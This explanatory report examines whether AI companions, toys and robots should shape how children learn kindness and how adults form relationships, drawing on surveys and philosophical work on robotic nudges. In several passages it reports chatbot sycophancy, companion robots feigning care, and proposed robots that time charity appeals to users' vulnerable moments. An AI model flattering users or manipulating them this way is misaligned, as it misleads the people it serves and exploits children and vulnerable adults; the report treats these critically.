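# Should Machines Shape How Children Learn Kindness and How Adults Form Intimate Relationships?

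## What the question is and which machines it concerns

AI companions are chatbots, toys and robots that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. These companions and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have begun to play a part in how children learn to care about others and how adults form close relationships. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about how much machines should influence either, and about whether it matters that the makers intended the influence.

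A four-year-old is playing with his friend Maya and won't give her a turn with his truck. A stuffed bear with a chatbot inside sits beside them. The chatbot's reply might be "Maya looks sad, maybe she could go next", a cheerful fact about trucks, or an assurance that the truck is his and he can keep it. Any of these replies could teach him something, and a parent in the next room may not hear it.

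Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report on a US opinion poll, includes an adult case. One respondent often argues with a boyfriend about how often they should be intimate, and tells ChatGPT about the arguments but never friends. "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning," the respondent wrote. Because the boyfriend takes no part in the conversation, ChatGPT has only the respondent's side of the argument.

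### The machines and their roles

According to Nyholm et al. (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*, researchers usually define a robot as a machine with a body, sensors that take in its surroundings and actuators that let it respond. A social robot can also interact with people in interpersonal ways. A well-known example is Paro, which looks like a baby seal and reacts soothingly to people. In this report, a companion robot is an AI companion with a body that can gesture, move and touch. Most AI companions have no body and exist as text or a voice on a phone. AI toys fall between the two. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessment* (2026) describes them as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices that connect to the internet to simulate conversation with children. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* notes that some target children as young as three.

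Whether a chatbot is a companion depends as much on how people use it as on how it was designed. Replika's makers sell it as a companion, while ChatGPT becomes one only when somebody treats it that way. People readily do so because they anthropomorphise, or attribute human qualities to things that are not human, as a child does when she says her teddy bear is sad. Nyholm et al. point out that a chatbot can prompt this without a face, because talking is already such a human thing to do.

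A machine can play three roles in adults' intimate lives. It can be a partner, as when a man exchanges affectionate messages with a Replika character every evening and thinks of her as his girlfriend. It can be an adviser that someone consults about a relationship with another person, as Elon's respondent did. It can also be a go-between, as when a dating app's software picks the men a woman will see, or a chatbot writes the apology that a husband sends his wife under his own name. An argument against one role may not apply to the others. The choice to take an artificial partner may mainly affect the person who makes it, whereas bad advice also affects a boyfriend who never spoke to the machine, and a ghost-written apology can mislead its reader.

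Using AI for advice seems far more common than using it for romance. Among the adults in Elon's poll who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 9% had used it for romantic chat in the past six months.

### Influence with and without an intention behind it

Some designers want to make people kinder. The ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin have discussed robots that nudge people to treat others better. A robot that prompts children to share would be an example. Some customers want this too. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed parents for *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), and many hoped that AI toys would encourage good behaviour.

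Some influence is unintended, such as that of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. Companies tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the tuning can make chatbots sycophantic. In Elon's poll, 35% of the social and emotional users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

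Small design choices can have the same sort of effect on children. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe two children, aged 5 and 6, who named an AI toy "Gremmy", put it to bed among their stuffed animals and came back to it all day. When the battery ran down, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he set off to search the house. The company presumably didn't intend to teach small children to solve such problems alone.

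Unintended social shaping occurs when widely used systems change a society's habits or norms without anyone planning it. Such influence can become intentional over time, as when a company learns that its system's flattery keeps customers and decides to leave it in.

### The terms of the dispute

Moral development is the process by which a child comes to notice, care about and act on the needs and claims of others. A toddler may offer a crying playmate her own blanket, and a few years later she may realise that he wants his and fetch it. Prosocial behaviour means acts intended to benefit others, such as sharing, helping, comforting or apologising. That intention is hard to observe. A researcher counting shared toys would score a boy as generous even if he handed another child his truck only because a toy bear plays a jingle when he shares.

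An intimate relationship involves strong emotional attachment, with or without sex. A couple who stopped having sex years ago but still tell each other everything have an intimate relationship. A one-night stand between strangers may not count as one.

Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by reasons and values they can call their own. A woman who leaves her partner after thinking through what she wants acts autonomously. If she leaves because a chatbot fed her anger back to her every night for a month, that is much less clear. (Engineers also call a robot autonomous when it can act unaided, which is a different matter.)

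A nudge is an attempt to steer behaviour without forbidding options or attaching significant burdens to them. The bear is nudging the boy when it remarks on Maya's sad face, since he can ignore the remark. If it refused to play until he shared, it would be imposing a burden on him for not sharing.

Paternalism is interference with someone for that person's own good, and it comes in three kinds that matter here:

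- Soft paternalism interferes where a choice is uninformed or not fully competent. A lonely widower believes that a human being types his companion's messages, and the service interrupts to tell him otherwise.
- Hard paternalism interferes against an informed and voluntary choice. The widower knows that he is talking to software, wants to go on, and the authorities cut him off for his own good.
- Moral paternalism interferes to protect or improve a person's character. An app blocks a user from abusing his artificial girlfriend because the habit would make him a crueller man.

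Moral paternalism can be soft or hard, depending on how well the person understands the choice. Whether the bear's prompting is paternalistic depends on what it is for. Prompting the boy for Maya's sake is not paternalism, because the benefit is hers, but prompting him so that he will grow up generous is mild moral paternalism. Parents do this every day, so with children the dispute is more about who may do it, and by what means, than about whether anyone may.

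### How children ordinarily come to care about others

Psychologists have no single agreed theory of this, but four processes recur in their accounts. One is attachment, the bond between an infant and the few adults who reliably look after it. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, held that a child whose carers respond to distress comes to expect that people are dependable. Many psychologists think this security also makes it easier to attend to someone else's distress. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe the everyday form of this care, which Harvard's Center on the Developing Child calls "serve and return", in which the child babbles, points or cries, the adult answers, and the exchange helps shape the developing brain.

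Children also imitate. In Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, children who had watched an adult hit an inflatable doll were more likely to hit it themselves. Children copy generosity as well as aggression. When parents correct a child, they can also explain what the child's act did to the other person ("she's crying because you pushed her") instead of simply punishing it. The psychologist Martin Hoffman drew attention to this practice, which he called induction. Children whose parents do this tend to be more considerate, though this may be partly because considerate children are easier to reason with.

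Shah and Murphy-Reuter also discuss repair after conflict, drawing on Dana Suskind's book *Human Raised*, which argues that friction in human relationships is useful. A child who has upset a friend must cope with the friend's anger, find out what she needs and win her back, and this may build empathy and resilience. A chatbot can disagree with a child, but it has no hurt feelings for the child to mend.

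The machine lacks reciprocity, in which each party has needs, can be hurt and responds to the other's needs. Roboticists often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean exchanging one favour for another, which a machine can do.

Machines might alter this learning through transfer, in which people carry habits or expectations from dealing with machines into dealing with other people. A child who orders a toy around might start ordering his sister around. Machines might also alter it through displacement, in which people give machines time or effort they would otherwise have given to other people. Research on both has barely begun. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that, in a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, only about 5% explored effects on relationships and attachment.

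### How many people use them

Published figures vary widely, mostly because having used a companion is different from relying on one. Five US surveys supply the main numbers. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* and 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Elon's poll screened 4,031 adult internet users in May.

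| What the question counted | Who answered | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI companion at least once | Ages 13–17 | 72% | Common Sense Media, 2025 |
| Use one a few times a month or more | Ages 13–17 | 52% | Common Sense Media, 2025 |
| Have ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | AI users aged 9–17 | 37% | Common Sense Media, 2026 |
| Do so at least weekly | AI users aged 9–17 | 13% | Common Sense Media, 2026 |
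| Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | Ages 13–17 | 12% | Pew Research Center, 2025 |
| Would discuss feelings or personal problems with a chatbot first | All aged 9–17 | 5% | Common Sense Media, 2026 |
| Any of seven social, emotional or entertainment uses in six months | Adult internet users | 27% | Elon University, 2026 |
| Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Adults | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues, 2026 |
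| Ever use chatbots for companionship | Adults | 4% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |

The 72% figure, the one most repeated in the press, counts any teenager who has ever used an AI companion. The survey's definition included using ChatGPT or Claude "as companions", and the examples given by Robb, one of the report's authors, include chatting about your day and role-playing with fictional characters. A teenager who once asked a chatbot to talk like a film villain could truthfully have said yes. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that, in the same survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with the bots. Reliance looks much rarer and is concentrated among lonely children. Of those who often feel lonely, 14% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever do.

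Elon's 27% needs the same care, because the most common of the seven qualifying uses was "to amuse or entertain themselves". When Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the poll, asked these users to describe their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool", 38% mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% something like a friend or confidante. That last group is about 5% of adult internet users. Yet 31% of the same people said yes when asked whether they consider AI a friend, so the different wording nearly doubled the share.

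Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults aged 18 to 29 used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those over 65. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that, in a study of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly chat with an AI romantic companion. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's 7% for companionship of any kind. Pew recruits its panel at random and Elon's figures for romantic chat are also low, so the 15% figure needs confirmation.

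Most figures on young children's use of AI come from parents. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, surveyed in December 2025, "have purchased or are considering purchasing" an AI toy. Because that figure combines owners with parents who are only considering a purchase, it remains unclear how many young children have one. In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a May 2025 survey of 3,054 parents of children aged 12 or under, 8% said that, as far as they knew, their child used AI chatbots. Ten months later, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds told Common Sense Media that they had used one. Pew's sample included younger children, which explains part of the gap, and parents may also be unaware of their children's use. Among teenagers, 64% told Pew that they use chatbots, while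 only about half of parents thought their teenager did.

### Five positions

People who accept all these figures still disagree about what machines should be allowed to do. Their views fall into roughly five camps.

- Machines should help to teach kindness, because a timely prompt to share or apologise can do good while leaving people free to ignore it.
- Children should learn to care about others from people, who can be hurt and can forgive.
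- Competent adults should be free to choose artificial partners, as they are free to make other unusual choices in private life.
- Artificial partners cannot give what makes intimacy valuable, above all reciprocity, however content their users are.
- The main danger is scale, because slight and often unplanned influences from a few widely used systems could change how whole societies treat children, friends and lovers.

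## The case for machines that encourage kindness

People are often less kind than they mean to be, because they are tired or distracted or don't notice that someone needs help. A companion robot might notice for them. Borenstein and Arkin's *Robotic Nudges* (2016) asks whether designers may build robots that nudge their owners to treat other people more justly. Their *Nudging for Good*, published later that year, asks the same question about robots that encourage empathy and gifts to charity.

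They think their robot's body gives it an advantage over a phone. It can tilt its head, cross its arms, come closer or pat someone on the back. They cite some evidence that people comply more readily when a robot shows emotion while making a request. A robot also doesn't lose its temper, as parents and teachers sometimes do, unless somebody programs it to. Its owner can decide which kinds of prompting to allow, which nobody can do with a husband or a friend. In *"Robotic Nudging" Might Make Us Happier and Less Embarrassed*, Arkin told Brown that the robot would resemble the angel on the shoulder in old films, without the devil.

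The case looks easiest to make for children. Borenstein and Arkin note that most people already accept nudging children, whereas interfering with a rational adult's choices needs more justification.

### Rawls and the toy truck

A designer who wants to make people more ethical first has to decide what "ethical" means. Moral theories sometimes conflict, for instance about whether to tell a lie that would improve someone's life. Borenstein and Arkin choose the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, assuming that the world would be better if more people acted justly. They use it mainly as an illustration and don't try to settle which theory is right.

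Rawls's first principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. His second allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they bring compensating benefits to everyone, and in particular to the least advantaged.

Borenstein and Arkin cite a 2008 study by the economist Ernst Fehr and two colleagues, in which young children chose how to divide sweets between themselves and another child. An aversion to unequal shares tended to develop between the ages of 3 and 8, and it was linked to parochialism, or favouritism towards the child's own group. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that a robot could strengthen the aversion and weaken the favouritism. For example, it could smile when a four-year-old hands another child his truck and look disappointed when he refuses. It might also steer him towards a child he rarely plays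 with.

They support this with Hyson and Taylor's advice to teachers that young children are more likely to develop empathy if adults make clear that they expect it but don't force it. A disappointed look fits this advice fairly well, since the boy learns what the robot's makers expect of him but still has the truck.

The connection with Rawls is looser. Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, objects that a follower of Kant or Aristotle could also approve of sharing. Rawls's second principle doesn't require equal shares either. Suppose a teacher gives one child an extra biscuit for helping the others reach the tin, and everybody ends up with more biscuits. Rawls could allow this, though a child who hates unequal shares would complain. The sharing example therefore depends on the widely held belief that small children should learn to share, and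 it would still hold if Rawls's theory were wrong.

Fehr's findings also leave a gap in the argument, because they suggest that children come to dislike unequal shares without any robot and don't show whether a robot's smile would speed this up. Borenstein and Arkin call for experiments to test this. Steering the boy towards unfamiliar children may be the more useful part of their proposal, because favouritism seems to develop alongside fairness, and fairness alone may not correct it.

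Parents who all want their children to share still disagree about how to teach it. Some would make a child give up a toy truck at once, and others would let him finish his turn. *A Metaethical Reflection*, a later paper by Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner, acknowledges this and concludes that there may be no single right way for a robot to teach a child to share. It adds that treating a child well may require the robot to have a detailed profile of him and read his mood. A robot that respected these differences would therefore have to watch the child closely.

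### Who holds the off switch

Borenstein and Arkin describe three "pathways" for how much control the user has over the nudges.

Under "opt in", the robot doesn't nudge until its owner tells it to. A woman who wants to give more to charity might turn on a monthly reminder. This option respects her autonomy best, since she has considered the influence and asked for it. But few people may bother to opt in. Many employees fail to join a retirement plan even when their employer offers to pay into it, and the people who most need a reminder to be generous are perhaps the least likely to turn one on.

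Under "opt out", the nudges run from the start until the owner turns them off. Most people keep the default setting, so this would reach far more people, but it would also mean that many live with an influence they had never thought about. Borenstein and Arkin cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's worry about "subordination to the technology", in which people feel that a device controls them when they should be controlling it.

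Under the "no way out" pathway, owners can't turn the nudges off, so anyone who dislikes them can only refuse to buy or use the robot. The justification would be that the good of society outweighs the owner's autonomy. Borenstein and Arkin compare this pathway to speed limiters in cars, and they even raise the possibility that a robot should warn the authorities when it can reliably predict antisocial behaviour. An owner could still ignore the robot's disapproval, so nothing is forbidden, but a companion that looks disappointed every evening starts to impose a burden if she can't silence it. Reporting her to the police would be quite different from nudging.

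The pathways work differently for children because a parent chooses the settings. Under all three, the boy with the truck can ignore the robot but can't turn it off. The choice of pathway determines how much control his parents have over the company's idea of good behaviour.

Borenstein and Arkin recommend none of the three, and they leave open whether anyone should build such robots. Their second paper adds ten questions for judging a nudge, such as whether the person is aware of it. In the later paper, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner are more cautious, writing that there are currently too many concerns to deploy an "ethical" robot that tries to reason like a human. Their objection doesn't rule out the toy-sharing robot, which could smile on cue without reasoning about ethics.

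### Is empathy a good thing to encourage?

The second paper is mostly about adults. Borenstein and Arkin use "empathy" to mean the ability to see the world from another person's perspective and to share that person's emotional state. They hope more empathy would lead to more charitable acts, though they admit people also give out of guilt or for a tax break.

They imagine a robot that uses personal details about its owner to encourage her to give to charity. If heart disease runs in her family, it might suggest a gift to the American Heart Association. It could look sad if she declined and happy if she gave. It would also choose when to ask, and they note that she is more likely to give if the robot can detect a "vulnerable moment". They warn that some owners might give more and more until they couldn't pay their bills.

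They expected such robots to change people's behaviour or mood for a short time, but doubted that the robots of 2016 could change anyone's character, partly because conversations with machines soon broke down. That reason no longer holds, since today's chatbots can keep a conversation going for months, but this doesn't show that chatbots improve anyone's character.

A more basic doubt is that empathy may not make people treat others well. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, cited by Borenstein and Arkin, argues that empathy is a poor basis for morality because it can lead to preferential treatment and is open to bias. The psychologist Paul Bloom similarly argues, in Klincewicz's summary, that empathy leads us to put too much value on the people we easily empathise with and too little on everyone else. The robot picks the heart charity because its owner's relatives have had the disease, although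 a stranger with malaria might need her money more. A robot that got better at arousing empathy in this way could make her both more generous and more partial.

Borenstein and Arkin assume that empathy and morality are importantly connected, and leave the dispute to others. A better reply might distinguish between ages. Klincewicz, who shares some of the doubts about empathy, reads the research on moral development as showing that emotional mechanisms, including those involved in empathy, matter especially in the young, and that reasoning becomes more important later. If that is right, Bloom's objection is stronger against a robot that tells adults where to send their money than against one that helps a small boy notice that Maya is upset.

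Another objection is that the robot displays feelings it doesn't have, such as disappointment when the boy keeps his truck. Borenstein and Arkin accept that the robots of their day can only display empathic behaviour, and that some users may find the display condescending. Others may believe that the robot really is happy because they gave to charity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks companion robots are unethical because they create an illusion of life. Arkin told Brown that he disagrees, and that such robots may be appropriate in some circumstances, such as healthcare.

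But a robot can encourage kindness without such a pretence. Borenstein and Arkin also mention prompts that remind the user of another person's needs and suffering. A robot that says "Maya looks sad" directs the boy's attention to someone who has feelings, and the statement may well be true. Parents do much the same in what Hoffman called induction.

Arkin's laboratory has worked on something similar for patients with Parkinson's disease. The robot estimates how ashamed or embarrassed the patient is, compares this with how the caregiver seems to perceive it, and steps in when the two differ widely. Arkin suggested to Brown that the method might one day extend to parents and children, or to couples in marriage therapy. This seems the most defensible form of the proposal because the robot's purpose is to help one person understand another, although it could misread either of them.

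### Training capacities with Stoic exercises

All these robots push people towards particular acts or attitudes, such as sharing or giving. Klincewicz, a philosopher, thinks this approach depends on settling disputes about moral theory, which philosophers are unlikely to do soon. He would instead have robots train the abilities behind moral judgement, such as taking another person's perspective, which matter whichever theory is right.

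For methods he looks to the Stoics, the ancient school whose surviving practical advice includes that of Epictetus, Seneca and Marcus Aurelius. He sketches how a robot could prompt five of their practices:

- Telling apart what you can and can't control. The robot might ask its owner how much influence she has over something that upset her in the news.
- Imagining a loss, so as to value a thing without clinging to it. The robot might ask how she would feel if her favourite cup broke. Epictetus recommended the same exercise for wives and children, and Klincewicz thinks that a robot should leave those alone.
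- Preparing for the day and reviewing it at night, perhaps with questions about lunch with a colleague or a small frustration with a partner.
- Staying in the present. Software that analyses language could detect that the owner is brooding on the past and point out something good about the situation.
- Thinking through the causes of anger and other negative emotions, so that over time they arise less often.

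The aim is what the Stoics called *oikeiosis*, widening the circle of people whose concerns we treat as our own. The Stoic Hierocles pictured this circle as a series of rings that run from oneself through close family, more distant relatives and neighbours to the whole human race. On this view, we can measure a person's moral progress by how far her concern reaches.

Suppose Anna has quarrelled with her sister over who should look after their mother, and neither has phoned for a month. A robot of Borenstein and Arkin's kind might look sad whenever Anna said she wouldn't call. She might give in, but the sad look wouldn't give her a reason to call. Klincewicz's robot might ask which parts of the quarrel she can control. She can't control her sister's temper, but she can decide to call. Anna has to think to answer, and she reaches her own conclusion even though the robot chose the question.

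Klincewicz acknowledges that his evidence is indirect. Cognitive behavioural therapy has roots in Stoic practice, and reviews of many studies find that it helps with anxiety and depression. But a treatment that makes people less anxious may not make them kinder, and Anna could become calm about never speaking to her sister again. The approach also favours some moral views over others. Klincewicz concedes that any choice of capacities involves some assumptions, and the Stoic ideal involves a large one, that a person is more virtuous the more cosmopolitan she is. Many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers.

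Klincewicz also considers whether the money would do as much good, or more, if it went to teachers, carers and therapists. He answers that robots could supplement their work. He argues that people prone to aggression are aggressive towards other people, so they may respond better to a prompt from a robot, and that a robot can spend more hours with them than any therapist can. He points to a study in which autistic children who practised joint attention (looking at the same thing as a partner) with a robot afterwards did better at it with a human being. The study is encouraging evidence about a social skill, but not about aggression or kindness. Klincewicz leaves open whether the benefits would justify the cost.

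### An adviser or a Socrates

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) address a different weakness, people's failure to live up to values they already hold. For example, someone who cares about the environment might throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. Their proposed software would ask her what she values, gather the facts and rank her options by how well they fit those values. It could also infer her principles from her answers to a series of questions.

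They model it on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no stake in the outcome and is always consistent. Firth's observer was supposed to give everyone the same answer, but theirs bases its answers on each user's values, because they want users to remain their own moral judges.

Some of their examples concern couples. The software might remember that a woman's partner is a vegetarian when she books a restaurant. They also cite a study that found more aggression in married people whose blood glucose was low, and suggest that a sensor could advise someone in that state to put off a difficult conversation.

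Anna may have told the adviser that she values family loyalty and fairness. It would weigh these against the information it has about the quarrel and recommend that she ring tonight. She remains free to refuse, and Giubilini and Savulescu think advice she finds hard to accept could be useful. They imagine a man who asks for strictly utilitarian advice, meaning advice to do whatever produces the most good overall. The software advises him to give away half his income. He might decide to give a third, or he might conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way, he has had to compare his principles with his judgements about a particular case and adjust one or the other, a process philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium.

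An adviser that serves the user's values will serve selfish ones too. Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters" so that it never recommended killing or stealing, and would consult a panel of moral experts about where to set them. This stops the worst uses and gives the experts some of the authority. But it does little for kindness, because the panel probably wouldn't forbid ordinary coldness towards a sister, so the adviser can help Anna be only as kind as she wants to be.

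In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that software that gives moral advice based on values the user enters leaves her too passive. She has only to accept or reject the answer, and she needn't understand how her values led to it. If the software stopped working, she might decide no better than before. They also doubt that many users would question the values they had entered.

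Their alternative follows Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs and let them find the weaknesses. The user proposes an answer first and always has the last word. In between, the assistant checks her facts, asks what she means by her terms, points out errors of logic and tells her when her view is far from common sense. It may also warn her that she is short of sleep. If Anna says that her sister should apologise first because she started the quarrel, the assistant might ask whether Anna follows that rule when she has started one herself.

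Of all these designs, this one requires the most reasoning from the user. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI could do better than human teachers at making people more moral only if it strengthens people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves.

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to favour no ethical theory, but it can't be entirely neutral. It presses users to be consistent, and they argue in the same paper that "it is good to be consistent" is a substantive judgement which someone could reject without logical error. They would also have experts in ethics help define contested terms such as "person". Somebody still has to make these choices, though they impose less than a rule about sharing does.

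A larger problem is that people can reason well and act badly. Giubilini and Savulescu point to patients with brain damage who know how they ought to behave but don't do it because they lack the normal emotions. An assistant that works through argument may convince Anna that she ought to ring without making her any more inclined to do it. The robot with the sad eyes may move her to act without improving her judgement, whereas a good human friend does some of both.

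After ChatGPT had become famous, an interviewee told Nautilus that nobody had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had approached Lara about it. Language models can now hold the kind of conversation it needs, but a sycophantic model would be bad at Socratic questioning, which can displease the person being questioned. The assistant would also be of little use to the boy with the truck, who is too young to examine his own arguments. It is the design that best respects a user's reasoning, but it suits adults, and the case for nudging is strongest with small children, who are least able to notice it or object.

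### The freedom to do wrong

The British philosopher John Harris objected to using drugs and other biological means to make people more moral. He argued that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, and that somebody who could not have acted badly deserves no credit for acting well. The same objection might apply to machines that encourage kindness.

It clearly applies to what Lara and Deckers call exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out because a brain implant directs them or they face penalties for disobeying. Lara and Deckers say that the implant would mean the death of morality, since people would no longer make moral decisions. People facing penalties could still disobey, but they would lose practice in judging for themselves. Society would also lose its means of correcting the machine. Lara and Deckers point to widespread nineteenth-century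 views about slavery and the role of women. A robot programmed by respectable experts in 1850 might have taught a boy to share his toys with some children and not with others.

The objection is much weaker against nudges. The boy can keep his truck, and a woman who sets a reminder to ring her sister is using her freedom. The objection has more force against a robot that waits for a vulnerable moment, because its owner could refuse but may never stop to consider refusing.

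The freedom to do wrong also harms other people, in this case Maya. Adults sometimes take a toy from a four-year-old for another child's sake, and few people think that this ruins his chance of becoming generous. The aim is for him to eventually share without being prompted, and parents help by stepping back as he grows older. A robot meant to teach kindness would also have to prompt him less as he needed it less, but a company that makes its money from continued use might not want that.

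## The case for leaving children's moral learning to people

Even if a company built a bear that prompted the boy less often as he grew more generous, some psychologists and philosophers would object, because they think children have to learn care from people. Their arguments could support the weak conclusion that machines shouldn't replace the people who look after small children, or the strong one that small children shouldn't have AI companions at all.

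### Friction

1. Children learn to care about others largely by dealing with people who have needs of their own, who feel hurt and who sometimes refuse.
2. An AI companion has no needs, feels no hurt and rarely refuses.
3. So a child who spends time with an AI companion instead of people misses some of the practice through which she would learn to care.

Suskind (2025), in *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids*, writes that children grow through "mismatches and repairs". For example, a father snaps at his daughter over spilt milk, feels bad and apologises. Suskind, a paediatric surgeon, thinks this builds resilience and the ability to manage emotions. But in her account the parent makes the mistake and repairs it, so it doesn't yet explain how the child learns to look after somebody else.

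In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, Grindal writes that most children under five assume that others see, think and feel as they do, and that a few minutes of sharing toys corrects them. A boy playing with a truck learns that his playmate wants it as much as he does, and that she may go home if he keeps it. Grindal worries about AI companions that never say no and never leave. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* similarly contrasts a toy that always complies with the three- and four-year-olds a child meets at school.

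A company could build a toy that refuses, such as a bear that says it is tired of trucks. If children need friction to learn patience, this might work as well as losing at a board game does. But Maya has a reason for refusing, which the boy can discover and do something about. The bear's tiredness is a pretence added by the company, so if he learns to wait until it has "rested", he has learnt a rule about the bear.

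It seems better for the toy to send the child back to other children, perhaps by saying, "Ask Maya, she knows a lot about trucks." *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a robot with a similar aim. Roball is a ball that rolls by itself, and its designers hoped it would get young children to interact. A machine like this doesn't need feelings, because any conflict happens between the children themselves.

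The bear could still do too much for the children. An essay on smart toys in Comment, a Christian magazine, draws on the psychologist Peter Gray's observation that children at free play act as their own legislators and juries. If the bear rules that it is Maya's turn, she gets the truck without either child having to negotiate, whereas they would still have to work it out themselves if the bear said only that Maya looks sad.

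The argument also depends on how much time the toy takes up. A boy who chats with a toy bear for half an hour and fights with his sister for the rest of the afternoon still has plenty of friction. Neither Suskind nor Grindal estimates how much friction a child needs.

### Habituation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. Bad practice makes bad builders, so learners need good teachers. Aristotle also thought that living among good people is a kind of training in virtue. Applied to toys, the argument would run like this:

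1. A child becomes kind by acting kindly, over and over, among people who are themselves kind.
2. An AI companion isn't kind, because it has no character and nothing to give up.
3. So a child can't become kind by practising with an AI companion, and she may pick up other habits from it.

When a grandmother gives a boy the last slice of cake, which she wanted herself, he sees that generosity can mean giving up something you want. A talking toy bear can praise sharing, but it can't set this example because there is nothing it wants to keep.

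Grindal also claims that young children learn to be like their companions. His example is an experiment from the early 1930s in which the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son Donald. Gua began to walk more upright and to understand language. The Kelloggs stopped after nine months, according to Grindal because Donald had started to behave like a chimp. The experiment is weak evidence about talking toys, since it involved only one boy and his playmate was a living animal.

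Aristotle's account also allows a role for a machine. He accepted that learners do just acts before they are just, often because somebody tells them to. If the bear prompts the boy to hand over the truck, the boy is practising on Maya, who is a person. He still has to come to share for her sake, and a bear that plays a jingle whenever he shares might get in the way of that. But the habituation argument counts mainly against children practising on a machine, and much less against a machine prompting them to practise on people.

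Even practising kindness on a machine may have some value. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) warns that abusing a robot may work against a child's moral development. If so, treating a robot gently could help. Studies of children and robots will have to settle whether either happens.

### Dolls, pets, stories and television

Children have long learnt some of their kindness from things that aren't people, such as teddy bears, which few people want to ban. This seems a strong reply to both arguments, though the comparisons differ a good deal.

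A girl putting a doll to bed has to imagine what the doll needs. The Hastings Center notes that with ordinary toys children make up both sides of the conversation, which exercises their creativity and language. Doll play therefore supports the critics' case, because an AI toy provides one side itself and leaves the girl less to imagine.

Pets have needs that a chatbot lacks, though few can explain what is wrong. A cat gets hungry, feels pain and scratches a child who pulls its tail.

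Stories and television give the toymakers a better comparison, since a picture book has no needs either. In 2005, the communication researchers Marie-Louise Mares and Emory Woodard pooled 34 studies of television and found that programmes showing kind behaviour had modest good effects on children. This is a real problem for the view that children can learn kindness only from people.

A parent can read a picture book first, and every child who watches an episode of a show sees the same one, but an AI toy makes up its replies for one child, often when nobody else is listening. The parent may also lose something when software reads the bedtime story. According to the essay in Comment, a parent who isn't there to hear the child ask why never has to think about the answer.

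### Deception

1. A young child can't reliably tell displayed care from real care.
2. An AI companion displays care that nobody feels.
3. It is wrong to lead a child to believe that something cares about her when it doesn't.
4. So it is wrong to give young children AI companions that display care.

Grindal thinks most preschoolers can still tell an AI from a human, but only because the machines pause too long or sound a little mechanical, which engineers can fix. A child can also recognise a machine without knowing that it doesn't care.

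Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), explain why a robot might mislead a child where a doll wouldn't. A child playing make-believe knows she is pretending and will say so. She doesn't control a puppet, but she soon sees through the illusion once she is alone with it. A robot, however, keeps moving and talking when no adult is there. Explaining the machine to her may not help much. In one study they cite, children still treated robots as possible friends after researchers had shown them how the robots worked.

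It is less clear who deceives the child. *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy* (Borenstein and Arkin) cites *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children* (Borenstein and Pearson, 2013) for the point that users may project onto a robot traits it lacks, such as caring about them. If so, the child partly deceives herself. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh notes that people who accuse a robot of deception assume it intends to deceive. A toy bear has no intentions, so the complaint has to be against the company. The company could have prevented its bear from telling a child that it missed her. Children may think plain bears are alive too, as the company could answer, but plain bears don't tell a child that they missed her.

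The most disputed premise is that such deception is wrong in itself. Sparrow, writing about robot pets, argued that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. Sharkey and Sharkey, by contrast, consider some illusions harmless, such as a puppet show where parents play along. They think an illusion becomes a harmful deceit when it draws a child into a false relationship with a robot, or when it makes her parents overestimate what the robot can do.

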